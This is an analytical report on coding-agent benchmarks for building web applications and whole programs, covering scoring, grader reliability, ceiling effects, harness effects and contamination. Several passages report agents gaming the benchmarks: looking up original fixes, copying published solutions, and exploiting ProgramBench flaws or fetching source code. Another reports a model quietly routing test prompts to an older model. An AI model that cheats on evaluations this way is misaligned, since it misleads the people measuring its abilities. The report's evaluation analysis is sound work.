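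Checking the finished code can reveal copying, but it can't rule out that the model remembered how the original solution worked. *SWE Atlas* (2026), the paper on Scale's benchmark, reports that agents' solutions had little text in common with the original fixes, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove there was no contamination. For example, a model could remember that cancelled bookings should stay in the database and write new code to keep them there. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes checking instead whether a model gives the same answer in separate sessions. But a simple task may have one obvious answer, which a capable model would give every time without having memorised it.

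The simplest precaution against prior exposure is to write a new specification after both models have been released and run both on it straight away. That specification and its solution can't be in either model's training data, although similar programs may be.

### Agents that find the answer instead of building it

An agent with internet access may find a published solution while it works, even if the model has never seen the task before. This is a different problem from contamination, and a tester can often prevent it by restricting what the agent can reach.

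Scale Labs changed its *SWE Atlas* data in July 2026 after noticing that models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the original projects' fixes. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had retrieved the original fix in 71% of attempts. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks it had apparently solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks again without access to the solutions. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks, though the model may have failed some of them the second time by chance.

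Looking up answers can exaggerate progress if newer models do it better or more often, as the change at Scale Labs suggests. Blocking internet access prevents this but, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't stop a model from reproducing solutions it memorised in training. Access is also harder to block when an agent builds a web application, because the agent may need to download libraries and read documentation.

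A new specification has no original solution for the agent to find, but the agent might still download an open-source booking system and adapt it. That may satisfy a company that just wants to book its rooms, but it is misleading as evidence of how well models build software from nothing. The tester should decide before the first run which outside code is allowed, apply the same rule to both models, and check the finished application for large pieces of borrowed code.

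### Comparing models or comparing products

One defensible way to find out how much the model contributes is to run both models in the same version of one harness, with the same rules for budget and internet access. Willison says of a SWE-bench leaderboard that giving every model the same system prompt matters for a fair comparison, but does not measure the quality of different harnesses or optimised prompts.

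A shared harness still isn't neutral. The very simple mini-SWE-agent can't condense a long conversation, and in one of Liu and Han's runs with it, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts. In Claude Code and OpenCode, which do condense it, this happened at most once. The model also failed most of the affected tasks in the other harnesses, so this lowered its score less than the 11 attempts suggest, but a longer project could be different. The best check is to repeat the comparison in a second harness. If the gain is similar in both, it probably comes from the model. If it is 2.4 points in one and 9.7 in the other, as it was between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the tester should report both figures.

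The other option is to run each model in its developer's current product, such as Codex for a GPT model and Claude Code for a Claude model. The results are relevant to customers, who will use the whole product, but they measure that product rather than the model alone. Dan and colleagues make this explicit by reporting most of their results by system, meaning the combination of model, effort setting and harness.

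A tester comparing successive models from one company can keep the harness constant by running both in the current product, if it still offers the older model. However, the company may have tuned that product for the newer model. To measure how much the product has improved in a year, the tester would instead compare today's model and harness with last year's model in last year's harness. The gain would then include the effects of every change to the harness, its instructions and the default effort.

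Suppose a developer spent days repairing an older model's build of an application but only an hour repairing a newer model's build. If the older model is still available, the developer can check how much of the improvement is due to the newer model by having the older one build the application again with today's harness and budget. If that build needs only half a day of repair, much of the improvement came from something other than the newer model.

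## Results on web applications

Two benchmarks test coding agents on whole web applications by having a browser agent use each finished application as a person would. Vibe Code Bench comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and has scores for many successive releases tested in the same harness. ViBench comes mainly from Replit, which sells a service that builds applications from text prompts. ViBench is stricter because it counts a build as a success only if everything works.

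### The design of Vibe Code Bench

Vibe Code Bench contains 100 specifications, each under a page long and written the way a non-technical person might write it. Fifty form a validation set, and the leaderboard scores come from the other fifty, which are held out. The benchmark's paper calls the validation set private in its text but public in a table. The specifications cover 24 personal apps, such as a habit tracker; 45 products that a founder might launch, such as a site for finding parking; and 31 internal company tools, such as a system for approving purchases. The invented room-booking application would fit in the last group. Tran and colleagues made 28 of the applications harder by requiring them to take payments, send email or do both.

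GPT-5 drafted the specifications and tests, and two product managers revised each one. A test may check only what the specification states or what a qualified engineer would infer from it.

The harness gives the agent a running database with login and file storage, a test version of a payment service and a mail server. The standing instructions also prescribe the main web framework, because Tran and colleagues found that applications built with freely chosen tools varied too much to test consistently. The agent still has to design the data and the pages and make everything start with one command, but it makes fewer architectural decisions than a developer starting from scratch would.

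The leaderboard lists a limit of five hours or 1,000 turns (agent actions) per application. However, Krishnan (2025) explains in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that Vals AI decided to rely on the time limit alone because some commercial products don't show how many turns they take. The agent receives a warning when 30 minutes remain. Without it, some models ran out of time in the middle of a feature and scored zero because their applications wouldn't start.

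### From substeps to a score

One specification that Vals AI has published describes Zeeter, a small social network. Members post messages of up to 280 characters, follow each other, like and comment on posts, and receive notifications. Guests can only read.

Ten workflows test Zeeter. Each workflow is a sequence of actions and checks, called substeps. One has eight substeps: sign up, write a post, edit it, check that only the new text appears, delete the post, check that it is gone from the feed, open the member's profile, and check that it is gone from there too. The whole benchmark has 964 workflows, 473 of them in the held-out half. The 964 workflows have 10,131 substeps, or about ten each.

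The scoring then works as follows:

1. The testing system starts the application. If it doesn't start, every workflow fails and the application scores zero.
2. For each workflow, a browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens a fresh session, carries out the substeps and marks each one as passed or failed.
3. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed.
4. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass. A Zeeter build that passes eight of the ten scores 80%.
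5. The model's score is the average over the fifty held-out applications:

score = (1/50) × Σ (workflows passed ÷ workflows tested).

An application with six workflows therefore counts as much as one with 23.

Under the 90% rule, one failed substep is enough to fail any of seven of Zeeter's ten workflows, because each of the seven has fewer than ten substeps. The other three have ten or eleven, so each can pass with one failed substep, even if that substep is the most important one. In two of these, a single substep at the end checks whether the right notifications arrived. In the third, a single substep checks whether sorting by "Trending" puts the more popular post first. A build with a permanently empty notifications page and a "Trending" button that does nothing could therefore score 100%.

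A correct build can also lose points. One workflow with six substeps requires a confirmation message after a member updates their profile. The specification doesn't mention this message, but a build that saves the changes without showing it fails the whole workflow. A reasonable engineer might include the message anyway, but this looks like a mild case of the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

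### How well the grading agrees with people

To check the browser agent, Tran and colleagues had people manually test 18 applications that three models had built from the same six specifications. Two of three reviewers graded each application without knowing which model had built it. The browser agent agreed with the reviewers on an average of 86.4% of substeps, slightly below the 88.6% to 93.6% agreement between pairs of reviewers.

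Agreement with the reviewers depends heavily on the grading model. When GPT-5.2 controlled the browser agent, its grades matched the reviewers' on only 36.1% of substeps. A benchmark that changed its grader without rescoring old builds could show a large improvement or decline caused by the grader rather than the models under test.

Scores above 90% can still be meaningful despite a disagreement rate of almost 14%. If the agent wrongly failed 14% of working substeps at random, a flawless application would pass only about 58% of its ten-substep workflows, yet several models score over 90%. The errors therefore probably cluster in a few difficult workflows, or consist partly of the agent passing features that people would fail. Some disagreements are also the reviewers' mistakes, since Krishnan reports that the agent was often more persistent than human testers in finding a feature. The study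 used builds by models from early 2026, so the rate may differ for today's more complete applications.

### Scores of successive releases

The leaderboard of 7 October 2026 gives these results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, all in the modified OpenHands harness:

| Model | Released | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 20.63% | $32.87 | 38 min |
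| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53.50% | $8.28 | 23 min |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 71.00% | $21.41 | 36 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 82.72% | $26.88 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 88.40% | $33.88 | 88 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 90.29% | $57.92 | 96 min |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is for the version with reasoning turned on. With reasoning turned off it scored 57.57%.

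The failure rate fell from 79.4% with Opus 4.5 to 9.7% with Opus 5.5, about an eightfold reduction in ten months. On the 473 held-out workflows, that is a drop from roughly 375 failures to 46.

OpenAI's main models followed a similar course:

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.09% | $1.53 | 31 min |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.61% | $2.57 | 31 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.50% | $17.75 | 83 min |
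| GPT-5.4 | 67.42% | $10.69 | 86 min |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.85% | $16.66 | 32 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.50% | $33.40 | 34 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.82% | $26.36 | 39 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.93% | $6.23 | 75 min |

The failure rate fell by a factor of 6.6 in at most fourteen months, from 79.9% with GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 12.2% with GPT-6 Sol.

In both series the biggest gain came in the winter of 2025–26. GPT-5.2 scored 29 points higher than GPT-5.1, released about a month earlier, and Opus 4.6 scored 33 points higher than Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. The GPT-5.2 gain fits Willison's impression that the model marked an inflection point, but he said the same of Opus 4.5, which did no better here than GPT-5. He may have been using Opus 4.5 in a harness that suited it better.

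The Opus 4.5 result is also strange. The model cost four times as much per application as its successor, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 at a fifth of the cost. If the harness lowered Opus 4.5's score, the eightfold reduction exaggerates the progress. From Opus 4.6 onward, the failure rate fell from 46.5% to 9.7%, almost fivefold in seven months. That is still a very large improvement, and it doesn't depend on the Opus 4.5 result, the most doubtful figure in the table.

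Tran and colleagues found that better models gained mainly by producing fewer applications that scored zero, so a 30-point jump doesn't mean that a model became that much better at writing each feature. A single fault can cause a zero. In Zeeter, for example, every workflow requires the tester to sign up, so a broken sign-up page fails all ten. An agent that notices and fixes that page could raise the score from zero to 80% or more.

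Noticing such faults seems to matter a lot. Across 16 models, those that opened their application in a browser more often while building it tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). GPT-5.2 opened its applications nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version from the same family. Nine of GPT-5.2's fifty applications scored zero and six scored 100%, while GPT-5.2-Codex had fourteen zeros and only one perfect score. The correlation doesn't prove that testing caused the better scores, since a more capable model may also test more. But much of the winter's improvement plausibly came from agents checking their work.

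Newer Opus models also do more work per application. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, the cost rose sevenfold and the time fourfold, even though the price per token fell by a fifth. Some of the higher score may come from this extra work, and a developer with a fixed budget would see a smaller gain. Newer models don't always cost more, however, as GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Sol for less than a quarter of the cost, though it took almost twice as long.

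### The ceiling effect

Opus 5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than Opus 5. Progress may have slowed, but the small gain could also reflect a *ceiling effect*, in which a test becomes less able to show improvement as scores approach the maximum. If a model already passes 88% of the workflows, its successor can score at most 12 points higher.

One way to allow for this is to calculate what share of the remaining failures each release removed:

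| Step | Points gained | Remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 32.9 | 41% |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 17.5 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 11.7 | 40% |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 5.7 | 33% |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 1.9 | 16% |

Each step gained fewer points than the one before, but the share of remaining failures removed was fairly steady for four steps and dropped only at the last.

Even that drop is weak evidence of a slowdown. The last gain was 1.9 points, or about nine workflows out of 473. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a standard error of 2.10 points for that model's score of 90.35%, so a difference this small between two models at this level could easily be chance. Some of the remaining failures may also be impossible to remove because the test or the grader is wrong. If, for illustration, 5% of the workflows rejected every correct build, the highest possible score would be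 95%, and Opus 5.5 would have removed 29% of the removable failures rather than 16%. On the same assumption, the share for the step before would rise from 33% to 46%, so faulty tests alone wouldn't explain the drop.

Scores near a test's ceiling can hide a large improvement. Two other Claude models, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, score 90.35% and 90.26% on Vibe Code Bench. But *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, a post by Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, reports that the share of the company's coding tasks with working results rose from 60.3% to 87.2% between the same two models. Those tasks are different, so Fable 5.1 could have improved at them but not at building web applications. Even so, the Vibe Code Bench scores alone don't establish that the two models are equally good at programming.

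The ceiling also makes it hard to judge whether extra spending helps. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on the benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent assigns parts of the work to others. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Teams may add little on one-page specifications, or scores may already be too close to the ceiling for a benefit to show.

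Agents that score 90% on this benchmark can't necessarily build 90% of the software people want. In *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026), agents explored 54 real websites and Android apps through the screen alone and then rebuilt them. The best of five frontier systems fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. This test measures how well agents discover what a product does as well as how well they build it, but it leaves much more room to distinguish future models.

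### Why the two versions of the benchmark don't form one series

Vals AI launched Vibe Code Bench in November 2025 and replaced version 1 with version 1.1 in February 2026. The new version has clearer login instructions and fuller descriptions of some of the tested features. Its browser agent also has new tools for controls such as date pickers, is better at waiting for pages to respond, and has sample files to upload.

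Most of these changes would help a good build pass. Under version 1, for example, a booking form with a working date picker could fail because the grader couldn't operate it. The same model could therefore score higher on version 1.1.

The leaderboard page nevertheless compares the two versions, noting that the best score on version 1 was 41.31% in February 2026 and that the current leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores more than double that on version 1.1. The gap is 51 points, but GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model in the benchmark's paper, had already scored 61.77% on version 1.1 by early March, so the gain within that version is about 31 points. The other 20 points come from the revised benchmark, from differences in which models Vals AI had tested, or both.

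Vals AI reran every model from scratch on version 1.1, so the scores for older and newer releases in the tables above are comparable in this respect. Scores for the older releases taken from articles published in 2025 would not be comparable with the newer ones.

### ViBench and ViBench 2.0

The first version of ViBench has 15 applications based on ones Replit users had built. *Vibe Check*, by Georgian, the investment firm that helped create the benchmark, explains that the team wrote requirements in plain English, with no technical constraints. The team then wrote test plans that follow a user's actions, such as clicking through a booking process.

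*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on these applications. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct build on the first try 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 42% of the time, while no model with publicly available weights exceeded 12%. The browser-based grader agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. The agreement rate on Vibe Code Bench was much lower, at 86.4%, though part of the difference may be because ViBench's test steps are easier to judge.

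ViBench also tests whether an agent can add features to an application. Adding features was easier than building from scratch when the agent was given a sound reference version. Seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend their own earlier code. In the room-booking example, an agent might write a first version that passes its tests but stores bookings in an awkward way, then struggle to add bookings that repeat every week.

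Replit's ViBench 2.0, released in November 2026, focuses on successive feature requests. It has 241 of them across 17 products, or about 14 per product, and 544 test plans. A build passes only if every plan passes. Suppose a model adds weekly bookings to a room-booking app, and cancelling a booking no longer frees the room. If a plan covers cancellations, the build fails, no matter how well weekly bookings work.

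Across three releases of one model family, pass@1 on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. A few lucky builds are unlikely to explain such a large improvement, but the result covers only the public products in a set of 17.

Replit has a commercial interest in these results, because evidence that agents can build working products from prompts is good for its business. But it also has a reason to want an accurate benchmark. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), Replit uses ViBench, together with trials on live users, to decide whether to adopt changes to its own agent, so a misleading test would lead it to ship worse versions. The results would be more convincing if a group that doesn't sell such a service repeated them. The public products make that possible, although contamination may inflate later results on them.

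### How far the two benchmarks agree

Both benchmarks show a very large improvement, but its size depends on whether one compares success rates or failure rates, so neither ratio alone shows how much coding models have improved. On Vibe Code Bench, the success rate of the Opus models rose 4.4-fold and their failure rate fell eightfold. On ViBench 2.0, the success rate rose almost eighteenfold, but the failure rate only halved, from 97% to 47%. One reason for the difference between the benchmarks is that ViBench 2.0 gives no credit for an almost finished product.

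Vibe Code Bench suggests that the largest gains came in the winter of 2025–26 and that little remains to be gained. ViBench 2.0 has too few releases to date a jump precisely, but its newest model still fails almost half the time. The most likely explanation for the difference is that agents can now handle nearly everything in a one-page specification but still struggle with a long series of changes to a growing product. Developers who build small internal tools may therefore see hardly any improvement from the latest release, while those with larger products could notice a big difference.

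The two benchmarks also show different cost trends. Cost per build more than halved across ViBench 2.0's three releases, but rose with every Opus release after 4.6 on Vibe Code Bench. Vals AI runs every model on Vibe Code Bench at its most capable setting, which favours high scores over low cost. Savings are still possible under that setup, as GPT-6.1 Sol's low cost shows.

### What both benchmarks leave out

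Neither benchmark is designed to test whether an application is secure. A room-booking system that lets anyone read the whole staff's calendar by changing a number in the web address could pass every test of booking and cancellation. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5.1 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks but passed the security checks on only 37.4%. The older Fable 5 passed those checks on 19.6%, so security is also improving, but from a much lower level. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it benefits from publicising such gaps.

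Functional tests also provide little evidence of how an application handles heavy use. The published Zeeter workflows involve at most two members, who sign in one after the other. If two people request the same room in the room-booking application in the same second, a poorly written build could check both requests for conflicts before saving either booking. Both people would then have the room, even though the build passes the ordinary overlap test. *SWE-WebDevBench*, which evaluated six app-building platforms, found scores as low as 6% for handling simultaneous activity, and no platform exceeded 65% on security. These figures come from only 18 combinations of platform and application type, so they are a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate for current tools.

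Long-term maintenance is even harder to test. Vibe Code Bench stops at the first delivery, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the code was readable or maintainable. ViBench 2.0 comes closer because it gives the agent a series of feature requests, and messy early code will probably make the later ones harder to complete. But it doesn't reproduce a year in which libraries release incompatible updates, real bookings accumulate in the database, and a new employee has to find out why an old report is wrong. A developer who accepts an application after an hour of corrections may still face that work later.

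## Results on whole programs and code repositories

The newest agents pass about 90% of the tests for small web applications, so larger programs and stricter scoring leave more room to measure improvement. In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, agents rebuild existing command-line programs after studying a copy they can run. In E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo, they build a code repository (a project's complete folder of source files) from a written specification. In all four benchmarks, a task counts as solved only if the agent's code passes every test.

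### MirrorCode

MirrorCode contains 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. The agent has to rebuild each program without its source code or internet access (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). It gets the documentation, example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI. Preliminary results came out in April (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*) and full results in June.

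The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including error messages. A copy of the invented room-booking application, for example, would have to reject a conflicting booking with the same error message, word for word. The agent could find that message by running the original.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent can see about two-thirds of them and run its code against them while it works. The rest stay hidden, so an agent that stores the expected answers instead of computing them will fail those tests. Epoch AI also scores each build in a separate environment without the original program, so the agent can't pass by secretly calling that program.

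In the first results, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Treating the 25 programs as a random sample gives the 26-point gain a margin of error about as large as the gain itself. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models attempted the same programs and tended to do worse on the same ones.

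GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs. Each model rebuilds the 15 medium and large ones in two languages, usually Go and Ada, and gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI's first results covered all 25 programs and more languages, with no time limit and a budget of 1 billion tokens for all but the large programs.

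A newer model's score on the leaderboard therefore can't be compared with Opus 4.7's 56%. Without the small programs, which every model could rebuild, scores will tend to be lower, but the larger token budget may raise them. The time limit matters too, since one of the largest tasks took an agent 19 days and cost $2,600. Even two leaderboard scores must be far apart to show that one model is better, because with 15 programs the standard error of a score near 50% can be as high as 13 points.

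### The gotree example

The most striking result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

At 40 hours a week, the engineer would work for 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as the agent. The range of this estimate is too wide to support a precise claim about speed, but even the low end implies that the agent did about two weeks of an engineer's programming work without help.

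The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI describes the task as solved in its main text but acknowledges in a note that it isn't under the benchmark's own rule, which requires passing every test. If the next model passed that last test, its score would rise as much as if it had learned to rebuild a whole new program.

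The agent could also run gotree whenever it was unsure what a command should do, which isn't possible with a new product.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reported far worse results on a similar task in May, less than two months before the full MirrorCode results came out. Its 200 open-source programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median length of 8,635 lines of code.

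The agent gets a runnable copy of each program and the documentation, but no tests and no internet access. It can use any programming language and has six hours or 1,000 steps. Nine models attempted all 200 programs, and none fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach 95% on any program.

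*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the hidden tests are too demanding because they can check obscure behaviour that the agent has no good way to find. Yang, Lieret and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. They also point out that the agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the original program.

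But the agent rebuilding the program has to think of the right input first. Another agent wrote the tests. It could read the source code and kept adding tests for parts of the program that earlier ones had missed, so it knew about unusual cases that the rebuilding agent could find only by guessing. Programs have a median of 770 tests each, and missing a few such cases is enough to prevent a complete rebuild.

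The word "impossible" in the title has turned out to be too strong. In May, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported the first complete rebuild. GPT-5.5 rebuilt the program at two levels of reasoning effort, once in C and once in Python. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists the model as completely rebuilding 0.5% of programs, which is one program, and almost rebuilding 13.5%.

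By September, the best scores were several times higher. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 7.00%, with a standard error of 1.81 points, and ranked third of 66. If Vals AI counts only complete rebuilds, as the benchmark's creators do, the model rebuilt about 14 of the 200 programs.

These later scores need some caution because, according to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team has reported agents exploiting flaws in the benchmark even with the internet blocked. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues allowed internet access in a separate experiment, a panel of models judged that three of the four models tested had cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so a tester can't rely on them to remove every build that involved cheating.

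### Why MirrorCode and ProgramBench gave such different results

Opus 4.7 took both tests within two months, under equally strict rules for success:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode, first results |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, with a median of 8,635 lines | 25, from small utilities to very large programs |
| Information | Documentation and a runnable copy | Documentation, a runnable copy and example tests |
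| Tests visible to the agent | None | About two-thirds |
| Budget | Six hours or 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens for most programs, with no time limit |
| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

The mix of programs explains only part of the gap. MirrorCode includes small utilities that every tested model could rebuild, but the nine models tested on ProgramBench failed to complete even its small programs, the smallest of which has 212 lines.

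The budgets look like a better explanation, although the limits rarely stopped the ProgramBench agents. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task but $251 on gotree. The ProgramBench agents submitted their work before reaching a limit in 98.1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 usually submitted after fewer than 20 steps and spent $0.33 per program. Giving these agents more time would have made little difference unless something also made them keep working.

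Visible tests can show an agent that its program is unfinished, and each failure shows it where to look. Without tests, the agent has to come up with its own checks and decide when they are sufficient. GLM-5.1's large gain on ICAE-Bench when given runnable examples supports this explanation.

Test exposure is therefore probably the most important difference between the two benchmarks, although nobody has isolated its effect by running the same programs with and without visible tests. If so, MirrorCode measures how far an agent can get when it can track its own progress, and ProgramBench measures how well it judges for itself whether the work is complete. A developer who gives an agent the specification and keeps all thirty room-booking tests hidden is closer to the ProgramBench setup.

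### E2E-SWE

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) states the required behaviour in the specification, so models don't have to discover it. Its 186 tasks in 11 programming languages are based on real repositories, with a median of 7,360 lines of code. For each task, a software engineer and a language model wrote new tests, then a specification that covers everything the tests check. The median specification has about 17,000 characters.

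The agent starts with an empty workspace, has four hours, and can't use the internet or see the tests. Ding and colleagues ran 13 models four times each in the same simple harness. Pass@1 ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. On earlier benchmarks of this kind, agents had produced complete builds for almost no tasks.

Scores on E2E-SWE are much higher than on ProgramBench, even though the original projects are about the same size. The models are newer and the requirements are clearer, but E2E-SWE also has fewer tests, with a median of 38 per task compared with 770 on ProgramBench. If a build had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 38 about 68% of the time, but all 770 less than once in 2,000 attempts. This exaggerates the difference, because real tests are not independent and one E2E-SWE test may check several things, but complete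 builds on the two benchmarks are still clearly not equivalent.

Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine the failed tests from 744 attempts by four models to find out how many failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. Opus 5 attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts, or 2.2%, into successes. Opus 5 was one of the four models, so it was partly judging its own work, but failures caused by the benchmark would have to be many times more common to change the overall picture.

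### Zero2Repo

Zero2Repo has only 17 tasks, but it shows more clearly how builds fail. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, 306 attempts in total. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, solved 15 tasks. It passed 505 of 507 tests on one of the remaining tasks and 308 of 320 on the other.

Across all combinations, 172 attempts failed. The judge program finished testing 121 of them, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, including 80 that passed at least 95%. These 95 programs would mostly work, but a user would still have a few faults to find.

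The other 51 failures never received a complete test result. The agent ran out of time in 28, stopped without submitting anything in 19, and reached a token limit in three. Testing of the last one was interrupted.

In an extreme case, Qwen3.8 Max solved six tasks, ran out of time on ten and failed to submit one. Every program it submitted passed every test. A successor that wrote the same code faster could score much higher, and a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that it was a better programmer.

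### Differences between successive releases

E2E-SWE provides the best direct comparisons of successive models. Ding and colleagues also ran the same models once on the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench, the older benchmark of Python libraries, so each pair of models has two results. The 95% margins below are approximate and calculated from the number of tasks. They are probably too wide, because the calculation treats the two models' results as independent and ignores the extra precision from repeated runs.

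| Older and newer model | E2E-SWE | Difference in points | NL2Repo-Bench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 22.6%, 51.9% | +29.3 ± 9.4 | 8.7%, 13.5% | +4.8 ± 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 | 51.9%, 67.7% | +15.8 ± 9.8 | 13.5%, 22.1% | +8.6 ± 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.1%, 61.2% | +15.1 ± 10.0 | 12.5%, 7.7% | −4.8 ± 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 11.7%, 36.7% | +25.0 ± 8.3 | 8.7%, 8.7% | 0.0 ± 7.7 |

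All four gains on E2E-SWE are too large to be easily explained by chance, but two may partly reflect higher effort settings. Opus 4.6 ran at a lower setting than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 ran at a lower one than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scores rose with effort up to the second-highest setting. The fairest comparisons are therefore between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and between the two Gemini models, because each pair ran at matching settings. The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in the first row also covers two releases, since Opus 4.7 came out between them.

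The NL2Repo-Bench results, by contrast, show no clear progress in any of the four comparisons. None of the differences exceeds its margin, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved five fewer tasks than GPT-5.5.

Ding and colleagues suspect that unclear requirements and overly strict tests make many NL2Repo-Bench tasks unsolvable. This is plausible, because models score lower on these tasks than on E2E-SWE, even though the projects are smaller and the models write less text to build them. Ding and colleagues' own benchmark could have the opposite bias. They removed faulty tests partly by examining where agents had failed, so they were more likely to fix faults that affected those agents than faults that affected only others. But this bias would have to be very strong to produce gains of 15 to 29 points for models from three developers.

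The other two benchmarks offer fewer pairs, and most have serious complications:

| Benchmark and measure | Older model | Newer model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, at least 95% of tests | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 3.0% | +0.5 ± 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, at least 95% of tests | GPT-5 mini: 0% | GPT-5.4 mini: 0% | 0 |
| ProgramBench, at least 95% of tests | GPT-5.4: 0% | GPT-5.5: 13.5% | +13.5 ± 4.7 |
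| ProgramBench, Vals AI's score | Claude Fable 5: 2.0% | Claude Fable 5.1: 7.0% | +5.0 ± 4.0 |
| Zero2Repo, every test | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 11.8% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 41.2% | +29.4 ± 28 |

The cleanest of these comparisons, between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, shows almost no improvement. The newer model almost rebuilt six programs instead of five, though at a third of the cost. On Vibe Code Bench, it scored 17.5 points higher than Opus 4.6. The difference between these results is a good reason to doubt that one number can describe how much a release improves software building.

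GPT-5.5 improved much more over GPT-5.4, but it ran at a very high effort setting, while GPT-5.4 ran at its default and submitted most programs after a few steps. The gain therefore comes both from a better model and from working longer on each program.

The Fable comparison is even less reliable. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed some test prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a safety measure, including every ProgramBench prompt. If that also happened when Vals AI ran the benchmark, the 2.0% is Opus 4.8's score, and the table compares models from two different product lines.

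The DeepSeek models differ in size as well as age, since Flash is a cheaper line than Pro. The newer model solved both tasks that the older one solved and five more, for $3 instead of $75. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five, the same model would have solved all five about 1 time in 16. This suggests that the newer model is better, but 17 tasks with one attempt each are too few to establish it.

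### How much of the improvement could be memory

All these benchmarks use open-source projects, so the models may have seen the original code in training. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them.

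That conclusion seems right, but the check can't measure how much memory contributed. The programs a model remembers could be harder than the others, so it might fail them despite some help from memory. A better test would compare remembered and unfamiliar programs of equal difficulty. The check also provides little evidence about whether a newer model remembers more than an older one, which is the main concern when comparing releases.

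Ding and colleagues measured this more directly. They divided each generated program, and the original, into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens. If G is the collection of sequences from the generated code and R the collection from the original, then

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|,

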